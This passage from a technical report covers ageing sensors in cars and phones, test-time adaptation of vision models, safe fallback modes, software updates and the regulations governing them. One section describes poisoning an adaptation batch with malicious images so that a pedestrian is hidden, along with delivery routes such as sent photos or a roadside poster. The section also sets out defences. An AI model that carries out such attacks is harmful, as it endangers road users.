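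can alter it. Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and a change's size is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. In practice p is a cautious estimate, because the method can test only a limited number of copies.

With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. In a small colour image with 150,000 values, a uniform change reaches this limit at about 0.0008 per value (0.32/√150,000), or about a fifth of one brightness level out of 255. Haze that brightens every value by 10 levels has a size of about 15, nearly 50 times the limit, so the guarantee is of almost no use for an ageing lens.

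The method is also slow. If the model takes 5 milliseconds per image, 1,000 noisy copies take 5 seconds, far too long for a moving car. The noise lowers accuracy, and the certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so the method can certify a wrong answer.

### Choosing the smallest repair

After release, the right repair depends on what caused the drop in performance. Pittorino and Roveri propose finding the cause, then making the smallest change that restores performance. They present this as an open research problem, because several causes can produce the same drop and a repair can change the data needed to identify the cause.

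If a camera has turned, the car can recalibrate it without changing the model. On a straight road, the lane markings appear to meet at a point in the distance, and a half-degree turn moves that point by about 15 pixels, as in the earlier example. If the car can locate the point to within 5 pixels from one frame, averaging 100 independent frames reduces the error to half a pixel, or about 0.02 degrees.

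If the lens has yellowed, the device can correct the image so that the model still receives the kind of image its developer tested it on. For example, if the lens blocks 20% of the blue light, dividing the blue values by 0.8 restores the colour, but it also amplifies their noise by 25%.

Other changes, such as fog or a mixture of haze and blur, are harder to reverse with a simple formula, but the device can adapt the model to them. If the model lacks a whole class of objects or contains a backdoor, the developer usually has to replace it.

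### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed model on the unlabelled data it meets in use. Tent, the method Wang and colleagues published in 2020, influenced much of the later work. It changes only the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a familiar range. Each of these layers calculates

x̄ = (x − μ)/σ, then x′ = γ × x̄ + β

where x is a feature, μ and σ are its average and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training.

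Tent first recalculates each feature's mean μ and standard deviation σ from a batch of new images. Suppose a feature had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and haze reduces these to 3 and 1. A value of 7 becomes 4. With the old statistics, its normalized value x̄ falls from (7 − 5)/2 = 1 to (4 − 5)/2 = −0.5. The new statistics restore it to (4 − 3)/1 = 1.

Tent then adjusts γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. With no labels, it can't calculate the model's error, so it reduces the entropy of the predictions instead:

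H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each class, and H is low when the model is confident. The method is used because confident predictions are correct more often on average.

Suppose a model chooses between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and the score for "no pedestrian" is ahead by s = γ × x̄ + β. With x̄ = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0, the lead is 1, so the probability of "no pedestrian" is p = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73 and the entropy is 0.58 (with natural logarithms). The derivative of H with respect to s is

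−s × p × (1 − p) = −1 × 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ −0.20

Because x̄ = 1, the derivatives for γ and β are also −0.20. A gradient descent step of size 1 raises γ to 1.20 and β to 0.20. The lead grows to 1.40 and the probability of "no pedestrian" to 0.80, while the entropy falls to 0.50. Real steps are much smaller but add up over many batches.

The step helps if the road is empty, but if a pedestrian is there, the same calculation makes a wrong answer more certain.

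On ImageNet-C, Tent reduced the error rate to 44.0%, compared with 50.2% for the noise-trained network and 49.9% for recalculating μ and σ alone. But when Wang and colleagues adapted a model trained on simple handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. The model already misread most of the photographs, so it had few correct predictions to reinforce.

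### Why small or unbalanced batches cause collapse

If a batch contains only one image, Tent can reduce the entropy by giving all the probability to the class the model already rates most likely. Larger batches make this harder because the same γ and β have to suit every image. A phone that takes one photograph at a time can't easily supply a larger batch.

*LeanTTA* (Dong, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with ResNet18, an image classifier, on damaged pictures in ten classes, and measured memory use on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a very small computer.

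| Method | Images per batch | Accuracy, damage changes abruptly | Accuracy, damage changes gradually | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 76.3% | 76.3% | 44.7 MB |
| Tent | 1 | 9.8% | 9.0% | 48.0 MB |
| Tent | 64 | 69.6% | 78.4% | 101.1 MB |
| LeanTTA | 1 | 79.1% | 79.1% | 44.7 MB |

Tent did no better than guessing when it processed one image at a time. With batches of 64, it helped only when the damage to the images changed gradually, because no single set of statistics suits a batch that mixes fog, noise and blur.

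Large batches can fail too if they contain the wrong mix of classes. Suppose a feature averages 2 when a pedestrian is present and 0 when the road is empty, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. In training, half the images contained pedestrians, so the overall average was 1 and the standard deviation about 1.1. A value of 0.3 on an empty road gave x̄ ≈ −0.6, which meant "no pedestrian". On an empty motorway, the whole batch averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the same value gives x̄ = +0.6, and the model may report a pedestrian. *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* notes that recalculating these statistics assumes a balanced mix of classes.

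*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes two fixes. EATA learns only from images whose predictions have low entropy, and SAR looks for settings where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the entropy. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes a third, AETTA, which estimates accuracy by randomly switching off parts of the network and checking whether its answers change. EATA and SAR still collapsed in the LeanTTA tests with single images, and EATA can't filter out confident wrong answers.

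LeanTTA avoids the entropy step. For each image, it blends the stored training statistics with the image's own, makes a prediction and then resets the model, so errors can't build up. The table shows a modest gain of about three percentage points. EATA did better, with 83.0%, when the damage changed gradually and a batch of 64 images was available.

### Malicious images in the batch

When a model adapts to a batch, one image can change the answer for another. In the pedestrian example, the feature normally averages 1. If an attacker leaves the pedestrian's image alone but replaces 4 of the 64 images in the batch with ones that have a value of 17, the average rises to (60 × 1 + 4 × 17)/64 = 2. A typical pedestrian has a value of 2, so it no longer stands out.

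*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) presents a less conspicuous attack. Earlier attacks pushed images towards a chosen class but also pulled in similar harmless images, so the model predicted that class suspiciously often. The new attack targets particular images and tries to leave predictions for other images unchanged. The paper reports that it works well even against existing defences.

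An attacker could get images into a phone's batch by sending them in a message to someone whose photo app adapts to new pictures. A poster at a junction might appear in dozens of successive frames from a car's camera. Both routes are plausible, but attacking a batch of image files is much easier than attacking through a camera lens.

Resetting the model after every image, as LeanTTA does, closes this route because nothing carries over. A developer can also limit how far γ, β and the statistics may move from their original values, but too tight a limit would prevent the model from adapting to real haze.

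### Does adaptation fit on a device?

Tent needs backpropagation, which works backward through the network to calculate how each parameter affects the entropy. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) points out that such methods can't run on a frozen quantized model without extra software. Rounding prevents it because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, which makes the derivative zero.

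FOA, an alternative for quantized models, tries different settings and keeps the ones that work best. According to *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks*, it needs up to 28 runs of the model per image. At 20 milliseconds per run, that would take more than half a second. LeanTTA needs only one run. On the Raspberry Pi, its 8-bit version used 11.2 MB, the same as the unadapted 8-bit model, but took 0.19 seconds per image instead of 0.16.

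Adaptation can lower overall accuracy if it is too slow to keep up with incoming data. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) sent ImageNet-C images to a desktop graphics card as fast as the unadapted model could process them. Tent took 2.43 times as long per batch, so it could handle only 41% of the batches. It raised accuracy on those from 18.2% to 40.3%, but if missed batches count as wrong, its overall accuracy works out to about 16.6%, below the 18.2% achieved without adaptation. Recalculating only μ and σ took just 3% longer than no adaptation and scored 30.8%.

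Stopping adaptation early can be even worse. When Sreeram and colleagues let the model adapt for one second and then froze it, Tent's accuracy on the remaining images fell to 0.1%, which is what random guessing among 1,000 classes would achieve. They attribute this to statistics that had not had time to settle. A phone that stops adapting to save its battery should therefore return to the original model or to the last version it checked.

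A phone could also adapt occasionally, for example while charging. *BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025) tested this approach and measured resource use on a Raspberry Pi 4B and a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics chip. SHOT, a method that treats the model's own grouped predictions as labels, was usually the most accurate. With 512 noisy pictures, it multiplied accuracy by 2.25 and used 8% more peak memory than the unadapted model. Tent brought no improvement with 512 pictures or fewer. No method helped significantly when the pictures contained many kinds of damage, as those a phone collects over a month of varied weather do.

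Energy measurements are rarer. *Green TTA* (White, 2026) reports that FOA, which adapts a model without labels, reached 57.9% accuracy using 0.0005 kWh. Training with correct labels on a tenth as many images reached 68.2% using 0.0008 kWh. A small labelled set can therefore give higher accuracy than a much larger unlabelled one, if the device can get the labels.

### Learning on the device

Some devices can rely on a person for labels. Sunaga and colleagues gave their vibration sensor a training button. In the earlier experiment, models trained in a quiet office failed beside a ventilation fan. A model that could retrain beside the fan learned the new background and detected abnormal vibrations again. But if someone presses the button when the fan is already damaged, the model learns to treat the damage as normal. A version for the Raspberry Pi Pico, a simple controller, needed only 176 kilobytes,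 but the model in the accuracy tests was larger and would not have fitted on it.

*Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator* (2026) reduces the work of adapting a model on the device by training only its last layer. A low-power AI chip runs the earlier layers, which stay fixed, and an ordinary processor trains the last one. This suits new classes that the existing features can already distinguish, but it can't recover detail that the earlier layers have lost.

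Current phones can train much larger models. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) trained small additions to a language model with 3 billion parameters on an iPhone 17 Pro. Each token, or piece of a word, took about 0.01 seconds and 0.04 joules. A run of 650,000 tokens would take about 1.8 hours and use about 26 kilojoules, or 47% of the battery. Heat cut the phone's speed to about half within minutes, and pausing didn't make up the lost time.

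The operating system also stopped any training that used more than about 6 GB of the phone's 12 GB of memory, and the app had to stay open with the screen on. A vision model for face or object recognition is usually far smaller, so it should need less memory and energy, but the same rules about background work would apply.

### Over-the-air updates

Developers can avoid these limits by training a new model in a data centre and sending it to the devices as an over-the-air update. The developer signs the file, and the device checks the signature before installing it. The signed package should include a version number. Otherwise, an attacker could send an old version with a valid signature and a known weakness.

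Local adaptation complicates signing, because a model whose weights have changed on the device no longer matches the signed file. One solution is to leave the signed model untouched and store the changes to γ and β separately. The device can then delete them when a new model arrives, since changes made for the old model may not suit the new one.

In a staged release, the developer sends the update to a small group first. If a fault affects one device in 1,000, a first group of 1,000 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one affected device, and a group of 3,000 has a 95% chance. If the fault instead affects only one in 1,000 old devices, and old devices make up 2% of the fleet, a random group of 3,000 contains about 60 old devices and the chance falls to 6%. The developer can raise this chance by including more old devices in the first group.

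A device can also run the old and new models on the same images while only the old one controls anything. If they disagree on 50 of 1,000 images, people need to label only those 50 to find out which model is more accurate, because the other 950 affect both scores equally. Running both models on every image would double the computation, but running the new one on one image in 100 adds only about 1%. The owner has to agree to upload the disputed images, some of which may show faces or homes.

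If an update fails, the device should be able to roll back to the previous version. Many systems keep two copies of the software, install the update over the inactive one and return to the other if the new version doesn't start properly. This check would not reveal that a model starts normally but detects fewer pedestrians, so the device also needs the monitors described earlier. A new face unlock network may represent the owner's face with different numbers, so the phone has to keep the old representation until it no longer needs to roll back.

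### Updates that harm older sensors

An update can improve the average and still make older devices less safe. Suppose 90% of cars have fairly new cameras and gain 2 percentage points of accuracy, while the other 10% have hazy ones and lose 8. The average change is

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = +1.0

so a developer who looks only at the average would release the update. This could happen if the new model relies on fine detail that a hazy lens no longer transmits.

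A better rule is to release the update to a group only if accuracy for that group doesn't fall by more than a set amount. The developer then needs to know each sensor's age and module and have enough labelled images from each group. Old cars could keep the previous model or receive one trained on images from worn cameras, but every extra version needs its own tests and security fixes. If the previous model contains the fault that the update was meant to correct, neither version is good enough, and a new camera may be the better repair.

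### What should the device do in the meantime?

Until a repair works, a car can drive more slowly. If it reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², it can stop within a distance d from a speed v that satisfies

d = 0.5 × v + v²/(2 × 7)

A car with a clear camera that detects obstacles at 80 metres can safely drive at up to about 109 km/h. If haze halves the detection range to 40 metres, the highest safe speed falls to 73 km/h, or to 58 km/h if the road is also wet and the car brakes at 4 m/s². The car needs a realistic estimate of its current detection range to choose its speed, and the failing sensor may be a poor source for that estimate.

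Pittorino and Roveri warn that a system can switch back and forth between modes when its signals are noisy. To avoid this, a car could slow down when its range falls below 40 metres and speed up only after it has stayed above 50 metres for a minute.

If a driver needs ten seconds to look up and understand the situation before taking back control, a car at 108 km/h covers 300 metres in that time. The car must therefore be able to keep driving safely for those ten seconds, and it needs another plan if the driver doesn't respond.

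That plan is usually a safe stop. A car at 72 km/h that brakes gently at 3 m/s² stops in 6.7 seconds and 67 metres. If all its cameras fail, it can use its motion sensors to follow the lane stored in its memory for that long. The accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s² from the earlier example adds only about 20 centimetres of error. But the car can't detect anything that enters the lane meanwhile, and stopping in a live lane exposes it to traffic from behind. A hard shoulder is safer if the remaining sensors can guide the car there.

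A phone has an easier choice, because it can refuse to unlock and ask for the passcode. In the earlier example, haze on the lens raised the owner's rejection rate from 2% to 16%. Someone who unlocks the phone 50 times a day would have to type the passcode eight times instead of once. The extra typing is annoying but safer than lowering the threshold.

The passcode then determines how secure the phone is. Anyone can force the phone to ask for it by covering the camera, and an owner who types it eight times a day gives people nearby more chances to see it. A six-digit code has a million combinations, and a limit on attempts makes guessing impractical, but neither helps once a thief has watched the owner enter it.

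## What must manufacturers prove over a product's life?

A camera can pass every test when a car goes on sale and still be inadequate ten years later. Technical standards describe how engineers should guard against this. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, though manufacturers often use them as evidence of careful work. Laws determine what manufacturers must show before and after the sale, but most duties after the sale concern software security, and few concern whether the model is still accurate.

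### One missed pedestrian and four standards

Suppose an eight-year-old car camera with a slightly hazy lens misses a pedestrian in fog. Four standards each cover a possible contributing cause.

| Standard | Subject | Possible cause in this case |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | A worn seal has let moisture into the camera |
| ISO 21448 | Systems that work as built but are not good enough, and foreseeable misuse | Fog hides the pedestrian from a camera that meets its specification |
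| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles, including its training data | The training images included no hazy lenses |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity over the vehicle's life | Someone has stuck a translucent film over the lens |

Possenti and colleagues assign hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262, and fog and other outside interference to ISO 21448. Faults with several causes often involve both standards and are easy to miss if a different team applies each standard.

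In the earlier fog example, an image kept 14% of an object's contrast at 50 metres. Suppose the detector needs 12%, and an old camera's hazy lens transmits 80% of the contrast that reaches it. One team tests a new camera in fog, and it passes with 14%. Another team tests the old camera in clear air, where it passes with 80%. In fog, the old camera keeps only 0.14 × 0.80 ≈ 11%, so the detector misses a pedestrian at that distance even though both teams reported a pass.

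Whether the haze counts as a fault depends on the camera's specification. If the specification requires 75% of the original contrast after 15 years, a camera that retains 80% has no fault, and its haze is a limitation to analyse under ISO 21448. If the specification requires 85%, the same camera is faulty under ISO 26262. If the specification sets no figure for an aged camera, the teams working on the two standards may each assume the other is dealing with the haze.

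Responsibility is also divided among several parties. The supplier guarantees the camera, the car maker combines it with a detector, a workshop realigns it after replacing the windscreen, and the owner is supposed to keep it clean. The standards mainly guide the supplier and the car maker.

Monitoring after the sale is similarly divided. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) reports that ISO/TS 5083:2025, a specification for the safety of automated driving, treats field monitoring and cybersecurity monitoring as separate parts. The paper combines them, which makes sense for sensors because an attack can look like wear.

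### What UN regulations require of a car's sensors

Many countries, including all EU members, use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. They base much of type approval on UN regulations, which government representatives negotiate at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Four regulations already in force are relevant here.

| UN regulation | Subject | Condition of the sensors | Monitoring after the sale |
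|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | Cybersecurity | No requirement on ageing | Watch for attacks and report at least once a year |
| 156 | Software updates | No requirement on ageing | Record which software each approved system uses |
| 157 | Automated lane keeping | Show that wear does not reduce detection below the minimum | Monitor and report critical incidents |
| 171 | Driver assistance under a driver's supervision | Allow for ageing, and detect blocked or misaligned sensors | Report serious crashes promptly and field data once a year |

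Regulations 155 and 156 cover security and control over software, not accuracy. Under Regulation 155, the manufacturer must assess threats to the car's electronic components. These can include a laser aimed at a LiDAR, but it is less clear whether they include a printed pattern on a road sign, which touches no part of the car. Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to protect against altered updates and provide a way to restore the old software or put the car in a safe state if an update fails.

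The manufacturer must also check whether an update affects any approved system. This check may not protect older cars, because an update could leave the results unchanged on a new test vehicle but reduce accuracy in cars with hazy lenses.

UN Regulation 157 contains the clearest duty on ageing. It has applied since January 2021, and a United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties. The original version covered motorway driving at up to 60 km/h, according to *UN R157* (2021), a page on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs. A later version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raised the limit to 130 km/h.

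Under Regulation 157, the manufacturer must provide evidence that wear and ageing will not reduce detection below the required minimum during the vehicle's life. For example, if a LiDAR must still detect a wall at 100 metres after losing 20% of its laser power, it has to detect that wall at about 112 metres when new (100/√0.8). The car must also check itself continually. The regulation suggests it could do this by confirming, after each start, that the system has detected an object at least as far away as its declared range.

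UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. It defines detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise an object, taking into account "deterioration of components of the sensing system due to time and usage" throughout the vehicle's life. But the definition doesn't specify how much deterioration to assume. The manufacturer submits a representative vehicle for approval, and this vehicle will normally be new, so evidence about its tenth year has to come from calculations or accelerated tests. The published tests described earlier did not compare their results with those from cameras in old cars.

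The system must detect failures that affect its safe operation, including a blocked or misaligned sensor, then safely end the affected assistance and warn the driver. For conditions such as fog, the system only has to "aim to" detect when it has reached its limits, and the manufacturer must justify to the authority why any limit it can't detect is still safe. So dirt on the lens and fog fall under different rules, even when they produce nearly the same image.

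Manufacturers must notify the authority as soon as practical of a crash that sets off an airbag or injures someone badly enough to need medical help, if the system was on at the time or in the five seconds before. Once a year they also report the distance driven with the system and how often it switched itself off because of detected failures or exceeded limits.

These yearly figures can easily miss ageing. If a camera deteriorates and the car doesn't detect it, the number of detected failures doesn't rise. Even detected failures caused by ageing may be hard to identify in the total, because the regulation doesn't require separate figures for old cars.

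### The new rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules voted for two matching sets of rules on self-driving cars. Countries can write the first, a Global Technical Regulation, into their own laws. The second, UN Regulation 185, provides for type approval.

As of October 2026, Regulation 185 is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the treaty's parties on 30 July and gave them six months to object. According to this official notice, it will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the rules were expected to enter into force sooner, within about a month.

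The new rules depend more on the manufacturer's own evidence than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system and submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk. It must then monitor the cars in use and report safety problems. The cars must also record safety-related data.

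*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft set no numerical performance requirements and required no particular technology. A car whose only sensors are cameras could therefore qualify if its safety case is convincing. The manufacturer must describe the weather and lighting in which the car may drive itself. A manufacturer that excludes fog doesn't have to show that the car can drive in it, but the car must still recognise fog before relying on a poor image.

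How the rules treat sensor ageing will depend partly on guidance, which can explain manufacturers' duties but can't add to them. One proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, covers any failure in the system's ability to drive within its declared conditions, including faults that produce no warning signal but that a human driver would notice. Under that reading, a slowly clouding lens would be covered even if the camera reported no fault.

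On reporting, SAE, an engineering association, suggested that reduced capability should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026)). This would avoid reports about every dirty lens. But the car has no record of pedestrians it didn't detect, so a manufacturer can't estimate how often sensor ageing causes these misses unless it looks for them.

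Work on the guidance and the rules continues. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda for a December 2026 meeting in The Hague includes in-service monitoring, safety of the intended functionality (the subject of ISO 21448), and end-to-end systems, in which one network handles most of the steps from sensor data to driving. A separate UN group plans to submit a reference document on AI in vehicles in June 2027.

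The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which require manufacturers to show in documents that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and during its lifetime. These rules and Regulation 185 concern how well the car drives, so they come closer than the cybersecurity rules to requiring that AI stay accurate over time.

### Do periodic inspections test the sensors?

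Type approval covers a vehicle type, and the follow-up checks in Regulation 171, normally done every two years, cover the factory's production. Neither covers an individual car that has been on the road for eight years. Periodic inspections do, but they generally don't test whether the car's cameras are clear or correctly aligned.

Directive 2014/45/EU requires cars to have a first inspection after four years and then one every two years. The minimum checks cover brakes, steering, lights and warning lamps for some electronic systems, but not the sharpness of a driver-assistance camera or the direction a radar points. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed adding tests of driver-assistance systems. Countries can do more than the minimum, and German inspectors already connect a device to the car's diagnostic port to check some electronic safety systems.

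A separate UN agreement on inspections had 17 parties and four rules when Bocharov (2021) described it. The rules covered emissions, general roadworthiness, gas-powered vehicles, and electric and hybrid vehicles. None was specifically for driver assistance.

A warning lamp can reveal only the faults that the car itself has detected. If the car's monitor misses a half-degree turn of the camera, an inspector who checks the lamp will miss it too. A direct test could place a target five metres ahead, where such a turn shifts the target's apparent position by 4.4 centimetres. But parking the car half a degree askew has the same effect, and on a car 4.5 metres long that puts one end only about four centimetres out of line. The inspector would therefore need to position the car precisely or measure its direction separately.

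### How long must a phone remain secure?

Two EU laws matter most for phones. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers the security of products with digital parts. The ecodesign rules for smartphones, Regulation (EU) 2023/1670, cover durability, repair and updates. Cars are exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act if they come under the vehicle safety law, Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, which has its own cybersecurity requirements.

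Since 11 September 2026, phone makers have had to report severe security incidents and security flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and one on a severe incident within a month of the fuller notification. The duty also covers phones already on the market. Most of the law's other duties start on 11 December 2027, including a support period that is normally at least five years.

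A manufacturer would not have to report a face unlock model that rejects its owner more often because the lens has become hazy, since nobody is exploiting a security flaw. The case for reporting would be much stronger if thieves used a printed mask to unlock phones. The law defines a vulnerability to include weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit, but that definition wasn't written specifically for misleading inputs to AI models. A manufacturer might argue that some of these attacks exploit an expected error rate instead of a flaw.

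The ecodesign rules have applied since 20 June 2025. Updates must remain available free of charge for at least five years after the manufacturer stops selling a model. If sales run from January 2026 to December 2028, the period lasts until December 2033, so a buyer at launch is covered for almost eight years and the last buyer for five. However, the duty applies to manufacturers "if they provide" updates, so they could argue that they need not develop any. The support duty in the Cyber Resilience Act should narrow this gap for security fixes.

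The ecodesign rules also help with worn sensors by requiring that repairers can get camera assemblies and microphones for at least seven years after sales of the model end. The rules set no minimum quality for an old camera, although they do require the battery to keep at least 80% of its capacity after 800 charging cycles. A comparable rule for cameras could limit the loss of contrast after a standard ageing test.

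### Does the EU AI Act require lasting accuracy?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must also monitor these systems after the sale. But these duties mostly don't apply directly to AI models on smartphones and in cars.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of the Act. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A car maker's duties on the accuracy of a pedestrian detector therefore come mainly from vehicle approval law. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, can mislead readers on this point because it describes many parts of automated driving as high-risk systems under the Act,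 with duties such as documentation and human oversight.

Ordinary face unlock is also generally outside the high-risk category, because the Act's list of high-risk biometric uses excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Other phone functions could be high-risk because of their use, such as an app that infers people's emotions from their faces, if that use is not banned altogether.

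The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emotion recognition and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU product safety laws. A car's detector does not come directly under the duty of lasting accuracy on either date.

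### The United States and China

In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate defects after the sale, as it is doing with Tesla's low-visibility warnings. US officials helped write the UN's global rules on automated driving, but those rules don't change US law by themselves. Sidley considers it almost certain that the US will not copy them into its own regulations. NHTSA asked the public about possible conflicts with US standards and the effect on innovation in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

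US manufacturers must report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that these reports may be incomplete, may include the same crash more than once, and can't be used to measure risk without data on how far the cars drove. In 2026, NHTSA sought to renew the reporting system for three years with fewer requirements. A crash report can lead investigators to a worn camera, but the reporting system doesn't require anyone to check cameras for wear before they contribute to a crash. Vehicle inspection rules vary by state, and Texas ended safety inspections for most private cars in 2025.

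No general US federal law sets a minimum number of years of updates for phones. Americans may still benefit from the EU rules if a manufacturer supports a model for the same period everywhere.

China has chosen more detailed national rules for cars. Its representative told the UN working group that the country's regulation on automated driving builds on the global draft and adds further provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China also has recommended standards on malfunctions (GB/T 34590) and on systems that work as designed but don't perform well enough (GB/T 43267), which are similar in scope to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Its standards for vehicle cybersecurity (GB 44495) and software updates (GB 44496) have been mandatory since January 2026. Like UN Regulations 155 and 156, these two cover who can change a car's software and how, so a car can comply with both even if its camera has gradually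 clouded over.
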